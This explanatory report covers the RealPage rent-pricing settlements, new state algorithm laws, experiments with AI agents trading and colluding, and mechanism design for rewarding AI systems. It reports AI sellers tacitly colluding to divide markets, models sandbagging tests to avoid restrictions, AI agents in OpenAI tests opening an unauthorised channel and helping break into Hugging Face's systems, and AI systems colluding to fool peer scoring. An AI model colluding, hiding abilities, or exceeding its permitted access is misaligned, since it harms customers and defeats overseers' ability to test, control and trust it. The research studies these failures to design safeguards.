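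The department sued RealPage in August 2024 and proposed a settlement on 24 November 2025. A federal judge approved it in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reports in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. According to the Justice Department, its terms require RealPage to:

- stop using competitors' confidential data when it recommends rents;
- train its models only on confidential data that is at least 12 months old;
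- avoid models that estimate effects for areas smaller than a state;
- remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' prices;
- accept a monitor appointed by the court.

RealPage paid no financial penalty, according to Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025), and did not have to admit wrongdoing. The legal publisher Mondaq explains that the terms last seven years, though the Justice Department can end them after four, and that the settlement sets no precedent for other courts. Critics quoted by Common Dreams objected that it lets RealPage use public data, and that fixing prices with public data is still price fixing. WSOC-TV reported that North Carolina's own case against the company was still active when the judge approved the federal settlement.

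Starting in late 2022, renters brought separate lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 large landlords. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that a court has approved settlements worth almost $360 million. The settlements cover people who rented between October 2018 and November 2025 in properties licensed to use RealPage's pricing software, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The companies deny wrongdoing, and the court never decided whether they had broken the law.

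For comparison, the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in 2024 that rent-setting software cost tenants about $3.8 billion in 2023 alone. The estimate depends on a model of what rents would have been without the software. If it is roughly right, the settlements recovered only a small part of the gain, and the prospect of paying them would not have deterred a landlord who cared only about profit.

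### The California and New York laws

California and New York changed their competition laws in October 2025. California's law has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers every industry. It forbids the use of a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and forbids anyone who uses or supplies one from coercing others to adopt its prices. It also lets a plaintiff start a case without presenting facts that rule out independent decisions. This makes shared software easier to challenge, but the law defines a shared algorithm as one used by two or more parties, so it still doesn't cover two sellers with separate programs.

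New York's law, which took effect on 15 December 2025, covers only housing. Multifamily Dive describes it as the first statewide ban on using algorithms to set rents. Newsday reports that the ban also covers software that suggests occupancy targets or other lease terms. According to CRE Daily's *Rent Pricing Lawsuit Faces New York Challenge*, the law is stricter than the federal settlement because it bars software from pooling landlords' data to set rents even when the data is public.

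RealPage sued before the law took effect, arguing that a recommended rent is advice protected by the constitutional right to free speech. In 2026 a federal judge blocked enforcement while the case continues. Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that the judge thought RealPage only "marginally" likely to win on its free speech argument. New York has asked the court to reconsider. Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* reports that RealPage opposes the request and that the order covers only part of the law. If RealPage wins, states may find it easier to regulate what landlords do with recommendations than to ban the recommendations.

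### A written ban and an enforced one

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written ban on collusion between AI sellers with rules that also imposed financial penalties. The experiment adapted a market that Lin and colleagues devised in 2024, in which two firms can each make two products. Each firm can make one product more cheaply than its rival can. The firms can collude without exchanging messages if each makes only that product and leaves the other to its rival.

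In Lin and colleagues' version, the price of each product is 100 minus half its total output, and a unit costs a firm 40 or 50 to make. When the firms compete, they make both products, sell them at about 63 and earn about 1,444 each per round. If they divide the market completely, they can charge 70 and earn 1,800 each.

The agents running the firms had instructions to maximise long-run profit. They saw up to 30 rounds of past results and could keep notes, but could not communicate. The researchers used three small language models from 2025 (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash), pairing each with itself and with the other two. They ran each of three conditions 90 times:

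- no rules against collusion;
- a written notice that prohibited dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that someone might be monitoring the firms;
- a public set of rules that a separate program enforced.

The enforcing program checked each round for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product. It first issued a warning, then took 35%, 75% or 100% of the firm's profit for the round, with a minimum fine of $200. It could also shut persistent offenders out of the market for several rounds. Firms that resumed making both products could earn relief from penalties. The researchers call this set of states and penalties a governance graph, and wrote the rules in a format that Elinor Ostrom helped develop for describing human institutions.

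The collusion score runs from 0 to 4 and measures how far the firms had divided the market compared with what competing firms would have done at the same costs.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

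The written ban had no reliable effect. The average score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 with Grok-4 Fast in both firms, but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with GPT-5 Mini. The enforced rules lowered the score in all six pairings. Using models from different companies did not reliably prevent collusion, which is some evidence that variety among sellers will not solve the problem.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the difference with the condition from the two-seller example, that the expected penalty (its chance multiplied by its size) must be at least as large as the gain from colluding. Under the written ban, the expected penalty was zero and the agents still had instructions to maximise profit. In Lin and colleagues' version of the market, complete division brings each firm about 356 more per round. A fine of 35% of the collusive profit is 630, which removes the gain if the chance of paying it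 is above about 56%. If the fine is 100% of that profit, a chance above 20% is enough.

The fines may not explain the whole effect. Under the enforced rules, each firm also received regular notices with its own status, its rival's status and advice to make both products. No group received these notices without the fines, so clearer feedback may have contributed. The rules also did not deter every offence. The program issued 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs.

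It also looked for the signs of market division that the researchers used to score collusion. Like the bankers at Wells Fargo, the firms could have satisfied the measure without doing what it was meant to encourage, by making both products but holding back their total output. Profits were 16% lower than in the condition without rules, which suggests more competition, but fines account for part of the difference.

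Real regulators rarely have the powers this program had. It monitored both firms' output in every round, applied fixed rules and took fines directly from profits. Its first penalty took effect, on average, in about the fifth round, while the renters' lawsuits over RealPage took almost four years to reach an approved settlement.

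## Experimental markets where AI agents trade for people

The AI sellers in those pricing experiments only had to make a profit. An AI agent that trades for a person must first find out what that person wants, then get it from agents with other owners. It will mostly do so within institutions that people designed for dealing with one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) points out that people designed these institutions assuming that oversight at human speed is enough, but AI agents may one day deal with one another more often than people do. Researchers have begun testing how these agents trade, first with real goods and then in controlled experiments where only the rules change.

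### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when copies of Claude, the company's AI model, bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees in San Francisco.

1. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate.
2. Each person got an agent with these answers in its instructions and $100 to spend.
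3. The agents took turns on a messaging platform, where they posted items, made offers and closed deals. They could not consult their owners.
4. The owners met and handed over the goods.

The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants rated the average deal at about 4 on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service.

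Anthropic also ran three copies of the market, in which no goods changed hands. In the real market and one of the copies, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two copies, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know which model they had.

| | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
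| Deals per person | About 2 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance of selling an item | 6.6 percentage points higher, but not statistically significant |

The median price was $12, so these differences matter. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The price estimates may be slightly too high, because Opus agents may also have found better opportunities.

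The people with the weaker agent hardly noticed. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A buyer sees the price but not what a better agent would have paid. Competition may therefore do little to drive out poor agents, since their users have no obvious reason to switch.

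A higher price only moves money from the buyer to the seller, so it doesn't make the market more efficient. The extra deals might make it more efficient, but Opus agents could have taken some of them from Haiku agents. The real market, where everyone had Opus, produced 186 of the 782 deals across the four markets, while the other three averaged about 199. These totals give no sign that a market with better agents trades more.

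An agent's instructions mattered less than its model. Agents whose owners asked them to bargain hard were no more likely to sell, and they did not pay less when buying. They sold for about $6 more, but nearly all of that difference came from the higher prices their owners had named in the interview.

Project Deal's participants were volunteers who worked together, were spending their employer's money and were mostly trading things they could do without, so they had little reason to trick each other's agents. A company that earned thousands of dollars from each deal would have more reason to try, and the experiment can't show how well the agents would have resisted such attempts.

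### What agents know about their owners

One agent in Project Deal correctly guessed its owner's taste but didn't know what he owned, and bought him a snowboard identical to one he already had. Anthropic's next experiment, *Project Swap* (2026), measured this kind of gap in an agent's knowledge of its owner. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy.

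Each person also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared this ranking with the agent's guess at it. The agents put 61% of pairs of books in the right order, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. They traded well with what they knew, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little. No exchange rule can fix this, because even a perfectly efficient market would allocate books according to the agents' mistaken guesses. Anthropic also repeated the trading dozens of times with other models and instructions, and again found that the model made more difference than the instructions.

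Agents can also fail to use information that is available. Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft tested this in Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market they released in November 2025. AI agents shopped for 100 simulated customers among 300 simulated businesses, such as restaurants and builders. The best models came close to the largest possible total gain when the search tool gave them the right businesses to choose from, but they did worse under more realistic search. All the models tended to accept the first offer. Replying quickly was worth 10 to 30 times as much to a business as offering better quality.

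In such a market, businesses would spend money on replying faster, much as fishing crews bought faster boats to get to the fish first. A platform might prevent this, without making the agents any wiser, by changing its rules to hold all offers until a deadline and show them together.

### The same traders under five sets of rules

In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) tested how much such changes matter. Four AI buyers valued an item at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four AI sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each agent could trade once per period. The best result is three trades, with gains of 70, 45 and 5, or 120 in total. A fourth trade would lose 35. Each agent knew its own value or cost and what had happened in earlier periods, and had instructions not to trade at a loss.

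Chupilkin kept all of this fixed and changed only how the agents traded:

- **Call market:** everyone submits a sealed price, and a clearing rule matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices.
- **Double auction:** agents arrive in random order, and each can accept the best offer so far, post a new one or pass.
- **Posted offers:** sellers post prices, and all the buyers choose a seller at the same time.
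- **Posted bids:** buyers post prices, and all the sellers choose a buyer at the same time.
- **Bargaining in pairs:** chance pairs each buyer with a seller, and they trade if the buyer's one bid is at least as high as the seller's one asking price.

Each of four models from 2025 played ten five-period markets under every set of rules. The table shows the percentage of possible gains they achieved.

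| Rules | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average | Trades per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 88.6 | 2.55 |
| Double auction | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 71.5 | 2.42 |
| Posted offers | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 | 1.52 |
| Posted bids | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 66.2 | 1.41 |
| Bargaining in pairs | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 56.4 | 1.91 |

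The call market requires the least of the agents, because once they have named a reasonable price, the clearing rule matches them with trading partners. When sellers post prices, several buyers can choose the same low-priced seller, who has only one item, while other sellers get no customers.

Even if all eight agents had been honest, bargaining in random pairs would have captured only 84% of the gains on average, because it often puts a keen buyer with an expensive seller. Gemini came close to that, at 81%. The other three lost much more because their bids fell below the asking prices.

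Posted prices also favoured the side that didn't set them. Buyers received 83.7% of the gains when sellers posted prices, but 14.3% when buyers posted them. In laboratory markets with people, the side that posts prices usually benefits, so a designer who relied on those results would have predicted the wrong result here.

The double auction also did worse than past experience suggests. Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder reported in 1993 that simple programs bidding at random captured nearly all the gains from trade in a double auction, as long as they never traded at a loss. Those programs could bid repeatedly, while Chupilkin's agents had only one turn per period. The agents were more capable traders, but this did not make up for having fewer turns.

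These agents earned no money, and their self-interest came from a few sentences in a prompt. Different wording could change the percentages, as it changed prices in the experiments of Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, although Anthropic found that owners' requests for tough bargaining had little effect. The differences in results between rules are more convincing than any single percentage, because every version of the market used similar instructions about payoffs.

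### When agents know each other's values

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that private information prevents some worthwhile trades. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether revealing it helps, using ten models, including several released in 2026. In most of the experiments, each model traded with copies of itself. Depending on the condition, the agents knew only their own values, also knew how the others ranked the goods or how their values ranked against one another, or knew everyone's exact values.

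An exchange of two goods shows how exact values can do harm. Suppose agent A has two units of X and agent B has two units of Y. Each unit is worth 2 to its owner and 5 to the other agent.

| Exchange | A's gain | B's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One X for one Y | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Two X for two Y | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| One X for two Y | 8 | 1 | 9 |

If A knows only that B prefers X, it can see that swapping everything would help both of them, but not whether B would accept one X for two Y. Once A knows B's exact values, it can see that B would still gain 1 from that deal, and A may hold out for it. Compared with swapping everything, A would gain 2 more and B would gain 5 less.

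Erdogan and colleagues selected a conversation as an illustration in which two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 agreed to these same three exchanges as they received more information. This was not typical of the model, which over 90 markets achieved 72.1% of the possible gains when it knew the rankings and 85.6% when it knew exact values. GPT-6 Luna also improved, from 68.9% to 79.0%, but GPT-6 Sol fell from 97.7% to 90.8%. Models that already found the good exchanges had little to learn from exact values except how much they could demand. When the researchers raised the number of goods from two to ten, good exchanges became harder to find, and exact values helped nine of the ten models.

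The largest losses came in an auction with three buyers and three sellers. Each trader submitted one price, and a rule like the call market's determined who traded. These are the results for five of the models.

| Model | Gains achieved, knowing rankings | Gains achieved, knowing exact values |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
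| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Suppose a buyer values an item at 100 and the seller's cost is 40. If each knows only their own figure, the buyer might bid 90 and the seller might ask 50, and they trade at the midpoint, 70. If both know both figures, the buyer may bid 45 in the hope of a bargain while the seller asks 95, and because neither can revise its price, they don't trade. Any price from 40 to 100 is a Nash equilibrium if both name it, but no trade can also be an equilibrium, for example when the buyer bids 40 and the seller asks 100. With full information, the agents know how much there is to divide, but not which division the other expects.

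Results were more mixed when agents bargained over a single item. With up to six messages, Grok 4.7 reached agreement in 80% of cases when it knew only whether a worthwhile price existed, and in every case when it knew the buyer's and seller's exact values. Every agreement creates the same total gain, so knowing the exact values made the outcome more efficient. It also made the outcome very unequal, with sellers who moved first getting 98.7% of the gains. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the designer cares about the total gain or how the agents share it.

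Erdogan and colleagues also tried giving the information to a mediator, which proposed the exchange with the highest total gain that both agents would accept. Results were close to the best possible when the mediator knew the exact values. In the same markets, agents negotiating directly had done better with rankings than with exact values. The mediator resembles the one in the revelation principle, but the researchers gave it the true values, whereas a real mediator would have to give the agents a reason to report them honestly.

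### Do AI agents report honestly?

Matching procedures such as deferred acceptance depend on honest reports. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had five AI agents apply for places with five others. The applicants played job seekers, school pupils or parents choosing a nursery. The agents negotiated freely for up to 30 rounds in two versions of the market and submitted rankings to a central procedure in the other five. The researchers ran 100 trials for every combination of market, scenario and set of preferences, or 10,500 in total.

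The central procedures generally produced more stable and more efficient matches than free negotiation. The AI agents also ranked honestly much more often than people, even though the agents knew everyone's preferences, which makes a profitable lie easier to find. In a comparable experiment, 45% to 55% of human subjects ranked honestly under deferred acceptance, and 65% to 70% did under an adjusted version that gives applicants better places but sometimes rewards lying. The agents exceeded the human rates under both procedures.

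The models' honesty did not closely follow the incentives, though. Top trading cycles, the method behind early kidney exchange, makes honesty a dominant strategy, yet it did not always produce more honest rankings than the adjusted procedure. Training may have given the models a habit of stating preferences plainly, or exposed them to advice that honesty is the best policy in such procedures. If habit explains the result, the honesty might not last once owners start choosing agents based on the places those agents win. Making honesty a dominant strategy would then matter more than it appears to now.

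### Rules that sustain cooperation

Language models are less cooperative in social dilemmas, where each agent gains by acting against the common interest, as in the example of the two polluting firms. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes CoopEval, which tested six language models on five cooperation problems under different rules and recorded more than 50,000 decisions. Recent models consistently chose the selfish action when they played each other only once.

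CoopEval compares four kinds of remedy. Agents can meet repeatedly, see a new partner's past behaviour, sign a contract with payments that depend on what each does, or let a mediator act for them. In the river example, the mediator could restrain a firm's pollution if both firms had delegated their decisions, and pollute on the firm's behalf if the other had not delegated. Two firms that delegate get 3 each, while a firm that pollutes on its own against one that has delegated gets 1. Delegating is never worse for a firm than polluting on its own, whatever the other firm does.

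Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four remedies can support cooperation in equilibrium whenever every agent would prefer cooperation to some Nash equilibrium of the original game. In practice, the models used some remedies much better than others. A score of 0 means everyone acts selfishly, and 1 means full cooperation.

| Rules | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.072 | 0.021 |
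| Reputation, with the records of past partners too | 0.227 | – |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record | 0.321 | – |
| Repeated meetings | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediator | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contract | 0.801 | 0.999 |

The last column comes from a calculation in which successful models become more common, as they might if users copied one another's choices. If a model made up 20% of the population and earned 10% more than average, it would make up 22% in the next round. Without a remedy, this process eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated. With contracts, mediators or repeated meetings, it favoured models that cooperated.

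Reputation did surprisingly badly, given that medieval merchants found it useful. Tewolde suggests that a contract states the consequences of each action, while an agent given a partner's record has to work out what it means. More detailed records were harder to interpret. The agents also had no way to agree on what counted as bad behaviour, whereas a Maghribi merchant had a fair idea of which acts his colleagues would punish. CoopEval tested only one or two forms of each remedy, so a version of reputation with an agreed standard might do better.

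The remedies can also help agents cooperate in ways that harm others. Two sellers who would like to keep prices high also face a social dilemma, and an enforceable contract would solve it at their customers' expense. Courts refuse to enforce such contracts between people, and a platform for AI agents would need a similar limit.

### Testing rules and models together

Both Chupilkin and Erdogan et al. conclude that designers should test rules together with the models that will use them. In Chupilkin's results, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a perfect score in the call market but was the worst of the four models in the double auction. Such testing is difficult because there are many combinations of rules and models, and new models appear every few months. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna belong to the same family, yet exact values hurt one and helped the other, so a test of one model may reveal little about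 its successor.

A designer who can't test every combination could choose rules that work tolerably well with any model. The call market's lowest score, 63.8%, was higher than any other rule's lowest score. But its advantage depends on what the agents know, since a similar auction lost more than a third of the possible gains when Grok 4.7 knew everyone's values.

Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, also calls for experiments that put matched groups of agents under different rules, but warns that agents may organise themselves in ways the rules don't cover. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents were supposed to work separately in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests. They found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files to share discoveries and divide up tasks. About 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company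 that hosts AI models, to find out how the tests worked.

The agents in Chupilkin's markets could not have done this, because they could only submit prices or choose among offers. Such an experiment can show how well a rule works when agents stay within it, but not whether agents will stay within it. Törnberg therefore proposes watching for informal cooperation, and measuring separately what a group of agents can achieve and whether it keeps to its purpose. Törnberg draws this argument mostly from research on human institutions and has not yet tested it on AI agents.

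Törnberg also expects good rules to interfere with each other. Openness makes agents easier to hold to account but can help them coordinate without permission, as the FCC found when bidders used public bids to threaten one another. Rewards for useful work can produce work that only looks useful. A rule that works well alone may therefore work badly with others, and most of the market experiments changed one rule at a time.

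Shared training is also a problem for rules that rely on independent judgement. Ten agents running on the same model may all make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. In Tewolde's later work, agents generally cooperated more when told that they were similar to their partner, but it made little difference whether the similarity score was meaningful or random. Experiments with copies of one model could therefore give a misleading picture of a market with many different models. Erdogan and colleagues checked for this by pairing four different models with one another. In all six pairings, exact values still reduced the gains from the auction, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points.

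## Rewarding AI systems whose aims and abilities are unknown

In most of the market experiments, researchers told each AI agent what the goods were worth to it, and the agent could do little except trade. A company that gives an AI system real work often knows much less about the system. Training gives the system its aims without anyone writing them down, and its abilities become clear only through testing and use. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) ask what a designer can still achieve with rewards and restrictions in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*. Their results are theorems about simple models rather than experimental findings.

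### What an AI system's preferences are

Economists can predict how people will respond to a tax without knowing how the brain makes decisions, and Bergemann and colleagues treat AI systems the same way. If a system's choices are consistent enough, it behaves as if it were trying to maximize something, and the designer can work with that description even if the system doesn't want anything in the human sense. A more literal reading takes the system's preferences to be whatever its training rewarded.

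There is some evidence of such consistency. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which GPT's choices often passed economists' standard tests for it. In a 2025 study, larger models were more likely to have transitive preferences, meaning that if they preferred A to B and B to C, they also preferred A to C. Preferences can still change with the prompt, so the theory applies to a system with a given set of instructions.

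### Honesty and obedience

The theory describes a system by its aims, the actions it can take and the information it can obtain.

1. The system reports what it is like. The report could be an interview, a test score or a record of past work.
2. The mechanism recommends what to do in each situation the system might meet, and attaches a reward to each action. An infinitely bad reward stands for a ban.
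3. The system learns more about the situation and acts, with or without following the recommendation.

An AI system can hide an ability by failing a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, but it can't pass a test that is too hard for it. In experiments, some models have underperformed after reading that a high score would lead to restrictions. Aims are harder to check than abilities, because a system with bad aims may be able to give the same answers as one with good aims.

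The ordinary revelation principle covers agents that only report information. An AI system also acts, so the mechanism must make it both honest and obedient, and checking each separately can miss a system that gains only by lying and disobeying together. Suppose a company restricts any system that passes a programming test, but gives any system that fails free use of a database because such a system seems too weak to alter the records. A capable system that wants to alter them can't do so if it passes, and it gains nothing if it fails on purpose and then behaves like a weak system. It gets what it wants only by failing on purpose and then altering the records.

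Bergemann and colleagues prove that a version of the principle still holds. The designer need only consider mechanisms in which the system reports honestly, follows the recommendation and never receives one it can't carry out. The proof is much like the ordinary one, but it also requires that a more able system can send every message a weaker one could.

### When a test of ability helps

In one model of testing an AI system, the right action is a number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, which the system can see and the human can't. The human's loss is the square of the gap between the system's action and the right one. The system prefers an action that is too high by a fixed amount, called its bias. With a bias of 0.3, it chooses 0.8 when 0.5 would be right.

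The human can set an upper limit on the action. If the bias is known and no more than 0.5, the best limit is 1 minus the bias. For a bias of 0.3, the limit is 0.7, which reduces the average loss from 0.09 to 0.054. A tighter limit would block too many justified high actions.

Now suppose there are two equally common kinds of system, and the weak kind can't take any action above 0.8.

| | Weak system's bias | Best limit for it | Able system's bias | Best limit for it |
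|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abler system is less biased | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Abler system is more biased | 0.1 | None needed | 0.4 | 0.6 |

In the first row, the able system passes the test, because failing would reduce its limit from 0.9 to 0.6, and the weak system can't pass. The human therefore does as well as if both systems' abilities and biases were known. In the second row, the able system would fail on purpose to escape the limit of 0.6, so the test is useless. The human can do no better than give both systems the same limit, about 0.71. Bergemann and colleagues prove that these results hold for a whole range of abilities, whenever bias steadily falls or rises with ability. If it does neither, a test can help with some systems and not others.

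The second row also compares the effect of a rule with that of better aims. With no limit, the average loss is 0.085. The shared limit reduces it to 0.047, and knowing which system was which would reduce it only slightly more, to 0.042. If the able system's bias were 0.1 instead of 0.4, the loss would be about 0.009.

This is a practical concern because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have policies that require stronger safeguards for more capable AI systems. Such policies make sense if more capable systems are more dangerous, but they can give a capable system a reason to do badly on the test. The model also assumes that the designer knows how bias changes with ability, which would be hard to know for a system more capable than any before it.

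### Scoring reports against each other

When no one can check a report directly, a second system's report may help. Bergemann and colleagues give an example with two systems, each of which has either a high or a low type. To make this concrete, suppose both systems inspect software that is equally likely to be sound or faulty. A system has the high type if it finds no fault and the low type if it finds one. If the software is sound, neither system finds a fault. If it is faulty, exactly one does, and it is equally likely to be either. Both systems always prefer to approve the software, but the human wants it approved only when it is sound.

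A low type knows that the other system is high, while a high type thinks the other is high with probability 2/3. The mechanism therefore treats each report as a prediction of the other system's report and scores its accuracy. The score is twice the probability predicted for the other system's actual report, minus the sum of the squares of the predicted probabilities. For a high report, this sum is (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9.

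| | Other reports high | Other reports low |
|---|---|---|
| **Score for reporting high** | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| **Score for reporting low** | 1 | −1 |

If the other system is honest, a high type expects (2/3 × 7/9) + (1/3 × 1/9) = 5/9 if it tells the truth and (2/3 × 1) − (1/3 × 1) = 1/3 if it lies. A low type gets 1 if it tells the truth and expects 7/9 if it lies. Both types therefore expect 2/9 more from honesty. The mechanism also subtracts from the reward whatever a system gains by approving the software, and allows only the action the human wants given the reports. If both systems are honest, the human always gets the right decision.

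In the general version, a lie may bring some other benefit, so the designer multiplies the scores until honesty is worth more than lying. If that benefit were 10, multiplying by 45 would be enough to cancel it. Bergemann and colleagues prove that with large enough rewards this method can produce any behaviour the systems are capable of, as long as no two types hold the same beliefs about the other systems.

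Qiu, Carroll and Allen used a related scoring method to train language models that they had earlier trained to deceive. The method recovered most of the accuracy the models had lost in that earlier training. The designer didn't need to know each model's beliefs, because a separate model predicted how one answer should relate to another.

### Linking two systems' rewards

A designer can also use one system's bias to correct another's. Suppose two systems each choose an action, and the human wants both to choose the right one. The first has a bias of 1 and the second a bias of −1, but the human knows only that the biases are equal and opposite. Without rewards, the first system goes 1 too high and the second 1 too low, so the total loss is 1² + 1² = 2.

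The designer now penalises both systems for disagreeing. The penalty depends on a number the designer chooses, which we can call the sensitivity. A lower sensitivity means a heavier penalty. When the sensitivity is 0.1, each system loses 4.5 times the square of the gap between their actions. In equilibrium, the first system then chooses an action that is 0.1 too high, and the second chooses one that is 0.1 too low. The table shows the first system's options if the right action is 0 and the second system chooses −0.1.

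| First system's action | Loss from missing its own target of 1 | Penalty for disagreeing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.45 | 5.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 |

The human's total loss falls from 2 to 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. With a sensitivity of 0.01, it would fall to 0.0002. Both systems have the same aims as before, but each now gives up most of what it prefers in order to stay close to the other. Because their biases are opposite, they end up near the right answer.

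The biases can differ in size, as long as the designer knows what the second bias would be for every possible value of the first, and the second falls as the first rises. The designer can then work out both biases from the gap between the two actions and correct for them with a more complicated reward formula.

### What the results depend on

Linked rewards can fail badly if the designer is wrong about the curve. Here are the results of using the same rewards, designed for equal and opposite biases, with other pairs of systems.

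| Actual biases | Loss without rewards | Loss with rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 1 and −0.5 | 1.25 | 0.14 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |

If both systems have a bias of 1, they agree on the same wrong answer and neither is penalized. Copies of one model, or models with similar training, could well share a bias. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that real biases may not lie on a known curve, and say the best way to link rewards in that case is an open problem.

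Peer scoring depends on the designer knowing what each type of system believes about the others. In the software example those beliefs are far apart, because a low type is certain that the other system is high, while a high type thinks the chance is only 2/3. If the two probabilities were 0.67 and 0.68, an honest report would score only 0.0002 more than a lie, and the designer would have to multiply the scores by 50,000 to cancel a benefit of 10 from lying. An error of 0.01 in the designer's estimate of a system's beliefs could then make lying the better choice.

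Multiplying by 50,000 is possible only if rewards have no upper limit. Bergemann and colleagues point out that raising a reward needn't cost any money, which is plausible when the reward is a number used in training but less so when it is a payment or a fine. In either case, the system has to care about the reward. If the two systems with opposite biases care about the penalty only a tenth as much as the designer expects, the loss is 0.55 instead of 0.02. If they don't care about it at all, the loss is 2.

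The mechanisms also rely on the systems not colluding. In the software example, honest systems expect an average score of 2/3 each. If both always reported high, they would get 7/9 each and would approve all the faulty software. Either could score even higher by switching to a low report, so they would need an agreement or repeated dealings to keep this up. Even without an agreement, one system might always report high and the other always low. They would then reject all software, sound or not, and neither would gain by changing only its own report. Honesty is therefore one of several Nash equilibria. Bergemann and colleagues leave to future work mechanisms that rule out the others, including ones that might deter collusion.

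They also say that current AI systems may not reason about one another's beliefs as the theory requires, and that their model covers only a single round. In practice, systems take long sequences of actions, and a designer may change the rules after seeing what the systems do. The economist Lynne Kiesling's main criticism, on the blog Knowledge Problem, is that nobody in the model can revise the rules when circumstances change. She suggests that this ability distinguishes an institution from a mechanism.

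Her alternative is a market for electricity in which household devices bid every few minutes. When the devices bid for too much power at once, the price rises and they use less. In a year-long American trial with more than a hundred households, those that paid the changing price reduced peak demand by 15% to 17%. The trial shows that frequent feedback can correct errors a designer didn't foresee. But it didn't involve deceptive bidding, so it is weaker evidence about systems with hidden aims.

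### When a contract can't cover everything

Rewards and contracts are both limited to what someone has thought to specify and can measure. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield used research on contracts from law and economics to analyse AI alignment. A designer who can't write a complete reward for an AI system is in much the same position as a firm that can't write a complete contract with a supplier.

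*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents that deal with one another. Suppose two firms' agents each write half of a program. Careful work costs an agent 3 and is worth 2 to each firm. Each gains 4 − 3 = 1 if both are careful, and nothing if both are careless. But an agent saves 3 and loses only 2 by being careless, whatever the other does. A contract can pay for delivering the code, but if nobody can prove how carefully an agent worked, the payment is the same either way and the agent still gains 1 by being careless.

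Their theorem concerns situations for which a contract can't set different terms. It assumes that, under any mechanism the designer can use, there is some chance of a situation in which none of the best outcomes is a Nash equilibrium. Self-interested agents in equilibrium must then sometimes fall short of the best outcome, so no such mechanism can eliminate the average loss.

The assumption already contains most of this conclusion, so the important question is when the assumption holds. Huang and colleagues prove that it holds when an agent can defect without leaving evidence, as in the software project, and when the gain from defecting is larger than any reward or penalty the designer can impose. They accept that the result doesn't apply if contracts are complete or if rewards for the right outcome are unlimited, so it doesn't contradict Bergemann and colleagues, who allow unlimited rewards.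 The version of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* published in May 2026 says that no "realistic" mechanism can remove the loss, while the conference abstract says that no "common" one can.

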